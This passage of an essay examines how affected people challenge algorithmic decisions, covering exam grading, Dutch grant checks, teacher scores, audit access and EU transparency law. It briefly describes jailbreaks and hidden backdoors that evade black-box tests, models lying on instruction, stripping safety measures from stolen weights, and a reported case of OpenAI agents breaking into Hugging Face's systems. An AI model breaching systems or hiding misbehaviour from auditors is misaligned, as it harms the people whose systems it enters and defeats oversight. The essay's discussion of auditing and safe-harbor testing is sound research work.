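Worker Info Exchange has used the findings in its organizing and policy work, and in November 2025 it demanded that Uber stop setting pay this way and compensate drivers. TaxiPoint, a British trade publication, reports that another group, DRA, is preparing a collective legal challenge for UK drivers over algorithmic management, pay and access to data. As with Shipt, the drivers can show in detail what happened to their pay, but they still need a court to decide whether Uber was entitled to do it.

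### England's exam grades in 2020

Students in England forced Ofqual, the exams regulator, to change course in four days. The government had canceled A-levels, the exams that decide university places, because of the pandemic. Ofqual asked teachers to estimate each student's grade in a subject and to rank the students from best to worst. For larger classes, its algorithm did not use the estimated grades. It predicted how many of each grade a school should get, based on the school's results in the previous three years and on how well that year's students had done in earlier exams, and then assigned those grades in order of rank.

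Suppose a school has 20 chemistry students, and the algorithm predicts two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. The student ranked third gets a B, even if she would have earned an A in the exam, because the algorithm gives the school only two As. A brilliant student at a school with a poor record was especially likely to lose out. In classes of five or fewer, where past results were too sparse to use, Ofqual kept the teachers' estimates. These were generous on average, which benefited private schools because they have more small classes.

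On August 13, 2020, students learned their results. The algorithm had set about 39 percent of A-level grades below the teachers' estimates. Students could compare their grades with their teachers' estimates and with their friends' results, and thousands did so on the same day. They protested in Westminster and outside their members of Parliament's offices, some chanting obscenities about the algorithm. On August 17 the government gave in and let students have their teachers' grades if these were higher. Scotland had abandoned a similar system the week before.

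Protest was the main force behind the change, but some people had also made the technical case. Before results day, Huy Duong, the father of one student, used published figures to predict that close to 40 percent of grades would fall. The Royal Statistical Society had offered Ofqual two experts in the spring, but would not accept the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted them to sign. Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old student, began a legal challenge with the help of Foxglove, a nonprofit that takes technology cases to court. Ofqual had published its method in a long technical report on results day, so journalists could explain in one sentence that the method was faulty because each student's grade depended on how other people at their school had done in earlier years.

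The students also had an unusual advantage because a replacement was ready: teachers had already submitted their own grade estimates. Ministers could abandon the algorithm without first designing a new system, and the students did not have to propose one. Under the replacement, however, the share of A-level grades in England that were A or A* rose to about 38 percent, from about 25 percent the year before, and universities had more qualified applicants than they had planned for.

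### The Dutch student-grant checks

Dutch students who lived away from their parents could get a larger grant. From 2012, DUO, the government agency that pays the grant, used a risk score to decide whose addresses to check. Students scored higher if they were younger, were in vocational education rather than at university, or lived close to their parents. Officials had chosen these factors based on their own assumptions about who cheats. Inspectors then visited the address, and if they decided the student did not live there, the student had to repay money and usually pay a fine.

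Lawyers were the first to notice that nearly all the accused students who came to them had a migration background. No single student could have seen this pattern, since the score did not include ethnicity. In June 2023 the broadcaster NOS and the investigative newsroom Investico reported the pattern after asking lawyers about several hundred cases. DUO stopped using the algorithm that month.

Like the housing agency in Somerville, the lawyers had seen only one side of the comparison. DUO could not supply the other side because it did not record students' origins. The education ministry hired the consulting firm PwC to investigate, and the nonprofit Algorithm Audit later used national statistics on students' backgrounds to make the comparison. Both confirmed the suspicion. Students with a migration background were more likely to be in vocational education and to live near their parents, so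 a score based on those facts singled them out.

The minister apologized in March 2024. That November the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the checks had been discriminatory and unlawful, and the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. The repayment included students who had broken the rules, because the government had gathered the evidence against them illegally.

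The students had little technical standing. Their lawyers and the reporters raised the suspicion, and professionals with access to official data tested it. The timing also helped. The Dutch government had fallen in 2021 over a childcare benefits scandal in which tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents, many from immigrant families, of fraud. A minister who ignored similar reports two years later would have taken a large political risk.

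### Was technical standing necessary?

The quality of the technical evidence is a poor guide to who won:

| Case | Who made the technical case | Who could compel an answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston teachers | Two academic experts | A federal court | District may not fire teachers over scores they cannot test |
| Shipt workers | Workers and an MIT researcher | Nobody | No concession on record |
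| Uber and Ola drivers | A data nonprofit and a lawyer | Dutch courts | Explanations ordered, with penalties |
| Uber pay | Drivers and Oxford researchers | Possibly a court | Legal challenge in preparation |
| English students | Statisticians, a parent and a student | Ministers, under pressure from voters | Algorithm dropped in four days |
| Dutch students | Lawyers, reporters, then consultants | A minister and a regulator | Checks stopped and money repaid |

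The students, who mostly shouted, got everything they asked for, while the workers got the least despite having the most exact figures. Someone could reasonably conclude that technical standing is a distraction, and that affected people should find a forum with power, put pressure on it, and hire an expert if a judge wants one.

Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the “Human in the Loop”* that ethical failure in AI is mainly a problem of power, belief and timing. In their experience, communities often identify a harm early and clearly, but institutions dismiss their accounts as anecdotal until the harm is widespread. They want closeness to harm to confer "standing, not suspicion", and they want communities to be able to interrupt a system before it spreads. Their organization, Measure, brought together about 409 residents in Austin,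 Texas, in 2025 and 2026 to discuss how the city should oversee AI. Measure says the resulting briefs informed the city's policy recommendations, though the essay names no system that Austin changed.

People near a harm often notice it first, as the Dutch lawyers' clients and the Shipt workers did, but they may not know its cause. A Shipt worker whose pay fell might have blamed the new formula when she had only had a run of small orders. For most of the workers in the sample, the formula had not lowered pay. If institutions believed every complaint, they would sometimes fix the wrong thing.

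A more serious objection is that a deployer can replace one flawed system with another. Houston has come close to testing this. In 2023 the state of Texas replaced the district's elected board and installed a new superintendent, Mike Miles, who announced a new evaluation system that August. The union sued again, this time arguing that the district had approved the system without consulting teachers and school committees, which state law required it to do, rather than challenging a formula (The Republic's *Union sues over changes in teacher evaluations prompted by Texas takeover*). About a week later the new board adopted a state-approved system instead, according to Community Impact's *Houston ISD adopts state approved teacher evaluation system in response to lawsuit* (2023).

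The win was fast and required no statistics, but in March 2025 the board approved another evaluation system of its own (Community Impact, *Houston ISD superintendent Mike Miles touts retention rate among high performing teachers*, 2025). Growth in students' test scores makes up 35 percent of a teacher's rating, and the district planned to use the ratings to help set many teachers' pay from 2026–27. Houston Landing's *HISD board approves new teacher evaluation system ahead of pay-for-performance plan* quotes the head of another teachers' organization telling the board that the system penalized teachers with high-achieving or bilingual students, nearly the same complaint the 2014 plaintiffs had made about EVAAS.

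This time the district had consulted more than 3,000 teachers and leaders. It dropped a plan to include student surveys because most school committees opposed it, but it kept the test scores. The 2017 settlement may be of limited help, since it covers only firings based on scores that teachers cannot check, not pay. A teacher who thinks the new measure is unfair therefore again faces the question of whether growth in test scores is a good way to judge teachers, which the court declined to answer eight years earlier. She would need to persuade the people who design the system, and for that she does need technical standing or an ally who has it.

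Technical standing seems to matter less for stopping a system than for influencing what replaces it. Students in England didn't need it because an acceptable replacement already existed. Shipt's workers could also have proposed one, the old rule, but they had no power to bring it back. Keeping up the pressure is also worthwhile because, as Cohen and Suzor argue, the mere prospect of a challenge encourages powerful organizations to stay responsive.

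A group can also win a rule that outlasts the system it complained about. The Houston settlement applies to any value-added score that a teacher cannot independently test, not just scores from SAS's product. If another vendor sells the district a secret formula for deciding whom to fire, the teachers can object that they cannot test it, without having to find its flaws. The union won this protection through one expert's failed attempt to reproduce the scores.

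### The campaigns that failed

People write about campaigns that worked, so a list like this one makes success look more common than it is. Even teachers challenging their scores have lost more often than the Houston case suggests. Loewus reports that the Houston lawsuit was one of more than a dozen that teachers' unions brought around the same time. In that case, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas discussed three earlier challenges to value-added scores in Florida and Tennessee, all of which the teachers had lost. It also mentioned Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant who objected to a secret program that had rated his risk of committing another crime. Wisconsin's highest court ruled in 2016 that a judge could consider the rating at sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence.

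One of the Tennessee cases shows how a sound technical objection can fail. Teachers who had missed out on bonuses complained that the state relied on scores with a confidence level of only 68 percent. The judge answered that a civil court can decide a case on a 51 percent likelihood, so relying on 68 percent must be rational. But the two percentages measure different things. A civil court weighs all the evidence about one dispute and asks which side is more likely to be right. A 68 percent confidence level describes how often a method errs when there is no real difference to detect. Out of 1,000 perfectly average teachers, about 160 would score more than one standard error below average by chance. The teachers might have lost anyway, because the constitutional test was so lenient, but nobody had to answer their objection on its merits.

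Other failures leave no court record. Every group in the table had something to compare the system's decision with. Shipt had published its old rule, English students knew their teachers' predictions, and the Dutch students' lawyers saw many cases. A job applicant whom a program has screened out usually has only a polite rejection. Other people have good grounds for a complaint but cannot wait long enough for a ruling. The twelve Houston teachers whom the union identified all resigned, retired or accepted reassignment before the termination process ended. When Smith ruled that teachers like them might have been entitled to check their scores, they had been out of their old jobs for at least two years.

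## What does secrecy prevent outsiders from finding out?

A system is opaque when people who want to judge it cannot see or understand how it works. Even an expert with access to the program behind Houston's teacher scores could not reproduce them. In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguished three kinds of opacity, which Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016) explains.

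Outsiders may be unable to understand how a system works for three reasons. The first is deliberate secrecy. Google, for example, hides the details of its search ranking from competitors who might copy it and from website owners who might manipulate it. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since most people could not read a company's code even if it published every line. The third is that some systems, such as chatbots with billions of parameters, are too complex for even experts to understand.

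People can overcome a lack of technical literacy by learning. AIDS activists did it with a glossary and a lot of rereading, and someone who gets hold of a scoring formula today can ask an AI assistant to explain it. Learning helps only indirectly against deliberate secrecy, because a person who understands models knows which records to ask for but still has to get the company to hand them over. Learning helps least with complexity, and Philosophical Disquisitions concludes that the only remedy is to redesign the system around something simpler. That is too pessimistic for accountability, because an auditor can measure how a model treats people without knowing why, just as doctors can establish in a trial that a drug works before anyone knows how.

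### What each level of access can show

Someone who sees only public outputs, such as her own rejection letter or a chatbot reply that a stranger posted, can show that something happened. If enough people pool their results, as Shipt's workers did, they may also find a pattern. But they can't show what the system would have done if one fact about an applicant had been different, because they didn't choose the inputs.

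Black-box access, meaning unrestricted queries to the system, makes that comparison possible. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum an auditor needs, because it produces evidence about the system itself instead of the company's description of it. An auditor can also use queries to estimate an error rate on a chosen set of cases and collect examples of failure.

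Seeing a model's outputs may be nearly enough to answer questions about discrimination. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small models that favored one of two groups to different degrees. They then trained a second program to estimate each model's bias from between 4 and 100 queries. When this program was reasonably large, more queries reduced its average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Letting it see inside the model helped by only 1 to 3 points. This is because the gap between two groups is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so it can be estimated from the outputs alone. These were toy models with five inputs each, but the same reasoning applies to a tenant score.

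Queries are much less useful for explaining a result. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a chatbot refuses a question, an outsider can't tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the reply. It adds that a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train their models on evaluators' questions.

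Internal documents and logs are evidence of what an organization knew and did. Design documents may show whether developers took a shortcut and how they responded when their tests found a problem. Logs record what the system received and returned in a particular case. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes what each party can usually access. A company that deploys another firm's model has the logs, its standing instructions to the model and a trace of any actions the model took, but not the weights or the training data. A regulator who arrives after an incident starts with inputs and outputs and needs the companies' cooperation to get more. A person with a complaint should therefore first ask the deployer for the record of her case.

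The records outsiders need may not exist. Verma and colleagues report that many developers treat documentation as optional and time-consuming, and that logging is often inadequate. Even after a serious incident, outsiders may get only limited access. According to Goyal and colleagues, after OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers conducted the only outside inquiry, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions.

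Training data can show where a fault came from. If a tenant-screening score misjudges people with housing vouchers, the records of past tenants used to train it would show whether the developer had included any voucher holders. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who examined widely used datasets and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. The data would also show whether a developer had used someone's copyrighted work. It wouldn't show how the finished model behaves, which depends on later training and on how the deployer sets it up.

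Developers are especially reticent about their training data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave 13 companies an average of 41 points out of 100 for openness, 17 fewer than the year before, and most did poorly in this area. Some of the drop may come from stricter criteria, which, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), include whether any third party has direct access to the data. IBM scored 95, so a company can evidently disclose far more than its rivals do and stay in business.

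With the model's weights, specialists can search for failures systematically. They can calculate which small changes to an input would push the output toward a failure. They can retrain the model slightly to see whether a dangerous ability the developer suppressed comes back. They can also examine activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes between input and output.

Goyal and colleagues tested whether a model's activations help to catch a dishonest company. They simulated developers who sometimes answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different, similar-looking input. A detector given only the final yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many queries it had. When it was also given the model's raw scores and activations, its average detection score rose to roughly 0.7 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). An outsider who suspects a company of faking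 its answers therefore has little hope of proving it from such answers alone.

Inside access has limits too. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognize when a language model was lying on instruction. With full access and plenty of data, the detectors scored 0.99 on that kind of lie but averaged 0.67 on kinds they had not been trained on. People who examine an open-weight model's inner workings may therefore still fail to understand them. A rejected applicant would also learn little from the weights if the deployer had added its own instructions and cutoff.

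*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outsiders can usually only query the leading proprietary models, and only as long as the developer allows it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that companies are becoming more restrictive as competition grows. But it also notes that users often see behavior that never comes up in controlled tests, so a company's own staff don't see everything either.

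### How many tests it takes to find a rare failure

Suppose a public agency's chatbot tells people whether they qualify for a benefit. An auditor puts 3,000 questions to it, drawn at random from the ones people really ask, and every answer is correct. If the chatbot fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of n correct answers in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A chatbot that gets one answer in a thousand wrong (p = 0.001) would pass a test of 3,000 questions (n = 3,000) without an error about 5 percent of the time. An auditor who sees no wrong answers can therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.1 percent, but not lower ones, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If people use the chatbot a million times, a failure rate of 0.1 percent means 1,000 wrong answers.

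A convenient approximation for the highest rate still in play is 3 ÷ n:

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 100,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | about 1 |

Auditors are usually in a worse position than this, because they rarely have a random sample of real use and instead make up questions they think are relevant. Casper and colleagues explain that this is why black-box tests often miss jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules) and backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training). If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, three million questions without that phrase will not expose the problem.

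Slightly deeper access can help. Some developers let testers see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that evaluators can then estimate the model's tendencies directly instead of sampling its answers repeatedly. If the model assigns a 0.1 percent chance to a wrong one-word answer, they can see that figure after a single query.

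A company that says its system never does something needs a very large number of clean trials to make this believable, while a tenants' group can refute it with one well-documented case. Small groups take a risk when they report finding no problems. If they test a system 30 times and report no failures, the company can quote them, even though 30 tests are too few to support its claim.

### When a test misses the decision

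An audit can also fail because nobody knows there is a system to audit. Kun describes a seven-stage account of AI audits whose first stage includes identifying that an AI system exists. Mary Louis's letter at least mentioned a screening service, but a job applicant who receives a bare rejection can't tell from it whether a program was involved.

Systems also change after the test. A developer may update its model several times a year, and a deployer can alter its instructions or cutoff overnight. The company can then answer any criticism by saying, perhaps truthfully, that the results are out of date. Auditors can guard against this by recording the date, the version and the exact inputs, and repeating the test after an update. But they can't rerun the old version unless the company keeps it available.

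Personalized outputs cause a similar problem. A chatbot that remembers past conversations, or a feed that adapts to what its user has clicked on, may treat an auditor's new account differently from the account of the person who complained. Auditors can set up pairs of accounts that have identical histories and differ in a single detail. They can also collect records from real users, as the Uber drivers did, but then they don't control the inputs.

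Some harms arise between organizations, and an audit of any one of them would find nothing wrong. For *Data Patching*, Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) interviewed 41 people in Bangladesh who had trouble using one institution's records at another. For instance, a hospital would not accept a valid local medical report, or an employer would not treat a qualification as equivalent. Often both institutions had followed their own rules. People tried to get around the problem by collecting the same evidence again, piecing together fragments or paying gatekeepers, but sometimes nothing worked.

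Many of these cases involved no AI, and the interviewees had all run into difficulty, so the study can't show how common the problem is. It does give some support to Sharma and Molamohammadi's warning about chains of hiring tools. It also identifies something that affected people are unusually well placed to know, because the person who carries a record from one office to the next may be the only one who sees both ends of the process.

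### Terms of service that forbid testing

Even where outsiders can query a system, the company may forbid them from testing it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of what testers do, such as trying to get around safety rules. Companies could close a tester's account without giving a reason. In the United States, they might also sue under laws against hacking and against breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works.

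Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote the paper, was one of the people this affected. He found that Midjourney's image generator produced what he and a co-author called "visual plagiarism". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning, and he soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. The company also added a threat to its terms for users who knowingly infringed someone's rights and cost it money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

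It is hard to say how much testing such rules prevent. Longpre and colleagues relied partly on informal conversations with researchers who had done the testing anyway, and they acknowledge that this leaves out anyone the rules scared off. They also found that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. But a university researcher with a legal department can risk breaking the rules more easily than a nurse who would be testing from the account she uses for her job.

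They proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would agree not to sue anyone who tests its system in good faith, reports flaws promptly, keeps the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and leaves other people's data alone. Under a technical safe harbor, the company would try not to suspend these testers' accounts and, if it did so by mistake, would reinstate them after a transparent appeal. Universities or nonprofits could vet testers so that companies would not choose who tests their systems.

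The proposal judges testers on what they did, so someone who sold a flaw instead of reporting it would get no protection, even if they claimed to be doing research. The promises would not bind prosecutors, though, and the vetting could exclude people the legal safe harbor would cover. For example, a tenants' association that followed every rule might still struggle to find a university willing to vouch for it.

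Companies have only partly protected outside researchers. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to some academic safety research after seeing an early draft of the proposal. At the time, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbors for security research but reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

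In January 2026, HackerOne, whose programs let businesses pay outsiders for finding security flaws, announced a standard safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorized testing and to support researchers if someone else does. Adoption is voluntary, and CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* named no company that had signed up. It reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own programs. OpenAI picks the members of its testing network, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic lets researchers publish the vulnerabilities they find but asks to coordinate the timing.

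### Where to send a report

A person who finds a flaw also needs somewhere to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting channels run by AI companies, security organizations and public databases of AI incidents. Only three accepted anonymous reports, which matters to a worker reporting her employer's software. One form had seven questions and another had 53. Many AI researchers did not know some of the channels existed, so a patient or tenant would probably be even less likely to know where to report a flaw.

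They propose a shared form with six required questions. The reporter's early answers determine which other questions appear. The form then produces a standard report that she can keep or send to several companies and databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in developing it, and an early demonstration was available when the paper appeared.

The form should reduce duplicated work. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they can't fix a fault without knowing the model's version, how the user reached it and where the user was, and most existing forms don't ask for all of this. But the 49 experts Longpre and colleagues consulted came from companies, universities, security groups and policy organizations, and the list included no union, tenants' group or patients' group. Nobody has to reply to a report, either. It may reach the model's developer but not the landlord or agency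 that used the model, and it won't reverse a decision.

### What Gender Shades changed without inside access

One well-known audit got results without any of the deeper forms of access. As a graduate student at MIT, Joy Buolamwini found that face-tracking software did not detect her face until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, then tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They submitted pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by gender and skin type. Their paper, *Gender Shades* (2018), reported that no product was wrong about more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, while the worst was wrong about 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women.

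All three companies soon released new versions. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies that the first audit had not covered. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

| Company | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
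| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

In the follow-up audit, the three companies that the first audit had named did better than Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named. This suggests that the publicity had an effect beyond the general progress of the technology. The comparison is rough, because there were only five companies and nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored the first time. The follow-up also used the same photographs, so the improvements may be smaller on other faces. Amazon objected that the auditors had tested an outdated version of its product, an objection that any company can make if it updates its product often.

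The audit still shows that outsiders can achieve something without seeing inside a system. It helped that anyone could pay to submit pictures, that the auditors knew the right answer for every face, and that the fault was a gap between groups, which outputs can reveal. Someone in Louis's position can neither submit test cases nor know the right answers. Buolamwini and Gebru were also trained computer scientists, so the case is better evidence of how far black-box access can go than of what laypeople can do with it. Lower error rates also don't settle whether anyone should use software to guess a person's gender.

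### When secrecy is reasonable

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A developer that has spent heavily on a model doesn't want competitors to copy it. Even letting outsiders query the model carries some risk, and Goyal and colleagues note that people have used queries to extract training data and to train cheaper imitations. Stolen weights could be dangerous as well as costly, because a thief can remove many of a model's safety measures with a little retraining. Logs contain private conversations, and checking one Houston teacher's score required data about her colleagues too.

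Secrecy best protects a system from gaming when people can easily fake its inputs, and is harder to justify when they can change those inputs only by doing what the system is supposed to reward. A Dutch student who learned that living near his parents made an inspection more likely could have registered a false address farther away. But if a landlord's score subtracts points for past-due accounts and an applicant pays one off to raise her score, she has become a better risk, and the landlord has lost nothing.

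A company can also use a real risk as an excuse for secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that appeals to gaming and trade secrets can mask self-serving behavior by the organization making the decisions. An outsider can't easily tell whether the company is guarding against that risk or serving itself, because the company is withholding the evidence. Cofone and Strandburg therefore want large disparities between social groups to create a presumption in favor of further disclosure, which the company could try to rebut.

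A company can disclose a model to auditors without publishing it. Casper and colleagues describe ways for auditors to run analyses on a model without being able to copy it, or to examine it on the company's premises under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. These arrangements meet most of the security objections. But affected people must then rely on an expert who may not be free to tell them what she saw. Some experts refuse such terms, as the Royal Statistical Society did with Ofqual.

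Cofone and Strandburg conclude that much less secrecy is justified once companies can disclose information in stages, or different information to different people. A rejected tenant could see which facts about her went into her score, an auditor could see the records of past tenants, and a court could see the formula. Goyal and colleagues similarly suggest that an auditor who can't inspect a model's internals might negotiate for more data instead. In their experiments, this worked well for measuring bias but poorly for catching a company that faked its answers.

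A group that suspects discrimination can therefore give up its demand for the code, if it has to, and insist on knowing how many people with and without vouchers applied and how many of each the landlord accepted. A company can release those figures without exposing its formula, helping applicants cheat or, if the groups are large enough, revealing anyone's private record.

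## Which laws give outsiders information or a hearing?

A tenants' group can write to a landlord asking how many voucher holders he rejected last year, and he can throw the letter away. If the group had a legal right to the figures, he would have to answer. Without established routes of this kind, Cohen and Suzor argue, groups have to spend more time and money just to get their views heard. Europe and the United States have created several, but each is open only to certain people or works only against certain organizations:

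| What an outsider can get | Law | Who can use it | Against whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data and an explanation of an automated decision | EU data protection law | The person concerned | Organizations that hold the data or make the decision |
| An explanation of a decision that AI influenced | EU AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | Deployers of listed high-risk systems |
| A regulator's attention | EU AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone | Organizations the Act covers |
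| Research data | EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Qualified researchers | Very large platforms and search engines |
| Bias figures for hiring software | New York City's Local Law 144 | Anyone | Employers hiring in the city |
| Safety plans for powerful models | California's SB 53 and, from 2027, laws in New York and Illinois | Anyone | Large AI developers |
| Internal documents and code | Court discovery | Parties to a lawsuit | The other side, and sometimes outside companies |

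### An explanation of one decision

The Uber and Ola drivers requested their data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. An organization usually has to answer such a request within a month, free of charge. When an organization has made an important decision about someone by automated means alone, that person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", have a human review the decision, and contest it.

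When one firm supplies a score and another business uses it, neither may take responsibility for explaining the decision, as happened with SafeRent and Metropolitan. A 2023 EU Court of Justice ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA narrowed this gap. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, explains that the score itself now counts as an automated decision if the business relies heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. If Mary Louis had applied for a flat in Vienna, she could probably have demanded an explanation from the scoring company.

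In February 2025 the EU court ruled on what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. Her credit score was actually good, according to the blog Recent Developments in European Consumer Law (2025), and she pursued a long case through the data protection authority and the courts. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not explaining the logic behind the check. The court that had to enforce this decision then asked the EU court what the company should do in practice.

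According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that a detailed description of every step is also not enough, because it is not concise and intelligible.

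The invented tenant score from earlier shows what this could mean. An applicant with three past-due accounts scored 350 and needed 400. She would learn from a useful explanation that each past-due account had cost her 40 points, and that with one instead of three she would have scored 430 and passed. She could then check whether she had three and, if not, dispute the score without knowing any statistics.

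The explanation would tell her much less about the design of the formula. The company has to describe only the data it used, so it might never mention that it ignored her voucher. She also couldn't tell from her own case whether voucher holders as a group do worse. Tenants could find out more by comparing their explanations, much as Uber drivers pooled their trip records.

The court also limited companies' use of trade secrecy to avoid giving explanations. A country can't have a general rule that trade secrets always prevail. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. This partly solves the problem that Cofone and Strandburg identified, since the company no longer judges whether its own reason for secrecy is good. But the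 customer may still see very little, and she depends on an official who can follow the technical material.

Further changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. One change, as the European Commission first proposed it, would let an organization refuse an access request if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A company could use that wording against workers who file requests together to prepare a campaign or a lawsuit.

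Americans have a narrower right under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. A landlord who rejects someone because of a screening report must name the company that supplied it, and the applicant can then get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it. This helps if the report lists an eviction that never happened, but not if the facts are right and the scoring formula is unfair.

### Explanations under the AI Act

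Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026) goes further than the GDPR in one respect, because it can apply even when a person made the final decision. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Wendehorst and Dorffner think Article 86 covers any use of the system that is likely to influence the outcome substantially, so an employer could not avoid having to explain by having a manager approve each rejection.

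The right covers only systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and only decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The list includes software for hiring and firing, grading students, deciding on public benefits, and scoring credit. Tenant screening isn't on the list, though a tenant's score based on credit history might count as credit scoring.

It is unclear when anyone will be able to use Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that most of the Act began to apply on August 2, 2026, and that amendments that summer left this general date unchanged. But the amendments postponed until December 2, 2027, the rules that determine which listed systems are high-risk, and Article 86 depends on that classification. Under the European Union's amended text, systems already on the market by then will come under the Act only if their designs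 change significantly afterward, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

Together, these provisions probably leave a rejected job applicant with no usable right under Article 86 before December 2027, and perhaps none afterward if the employer keeps its old software. A lawyer could argue otherwise, because White & Case read the delay as limited to Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But Chapter III contains the duty to tell people that a high-risk system has been used on them, so many applicants won't know before December 2027 that they have anything to ask about.

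### Complaints to a regulator

The AI Act's right to complain is much broader. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think an organization has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces it, even if they aren't a victim. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these regulators can obtain a company's documentation, data sets and source code. A tenants' group with a well-supported suspicion could therefore prompt an inquiry that reaches material the group would never see.

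However, the regulator only has to take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures. Article 85 doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision, and Wendehorst and Dorffner question whether the right to complain counts as a remedy. In Bovens's terms, the complainant can alert a forum but can't make it question anyone.

Many countries were also slow to set up the forum. Governments were supposed to designate their authorities by August 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, found that nine of the 27 member states had named both required authorities by June 17, 2026. A month later, the law blog Data Protection Report (2026) predicted that the process would continue for months or years.

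Since the amendments, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises most companies whose AI product runs on their own general-purpose model, as ChatGPT does. The Office can act on an individual's complaint, inspect a company's offices, order the company to provide access to its system, and fine it. A company under investigation has a right to see part of the Office's file, but the amendments give the complainant no such right and set no deadline for answering her. If a national regulator sends a reasoned request, however, the Office must say within four months whether it will act, so a complainant may do better to persuade her own country's regulator to send one.

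### Data for researchers

Complaints and requests for explanations start with a suspicion about a particular system or decision, but studying how a platform treats millions of people requires data from the platform. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives researchers a way to get that data. It applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it doesn't cover landlords, schools or ordinary employers.

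To obtain internal data, an outsider must become a "vetted researcher". She must belong to a research organization such as a university, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds her work. She must also show that she needs the data and can keep it secure, and commit to publishing her results for free. Her project must concern either a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to elections or fundamental rights, or the platform's efforts to reduce such a risk.

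The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides on the application and sends the platform a request. The platform then has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that releasing it would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest another way to provide what the researcher needs. A public authority makes the final decision on secrecy, as in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

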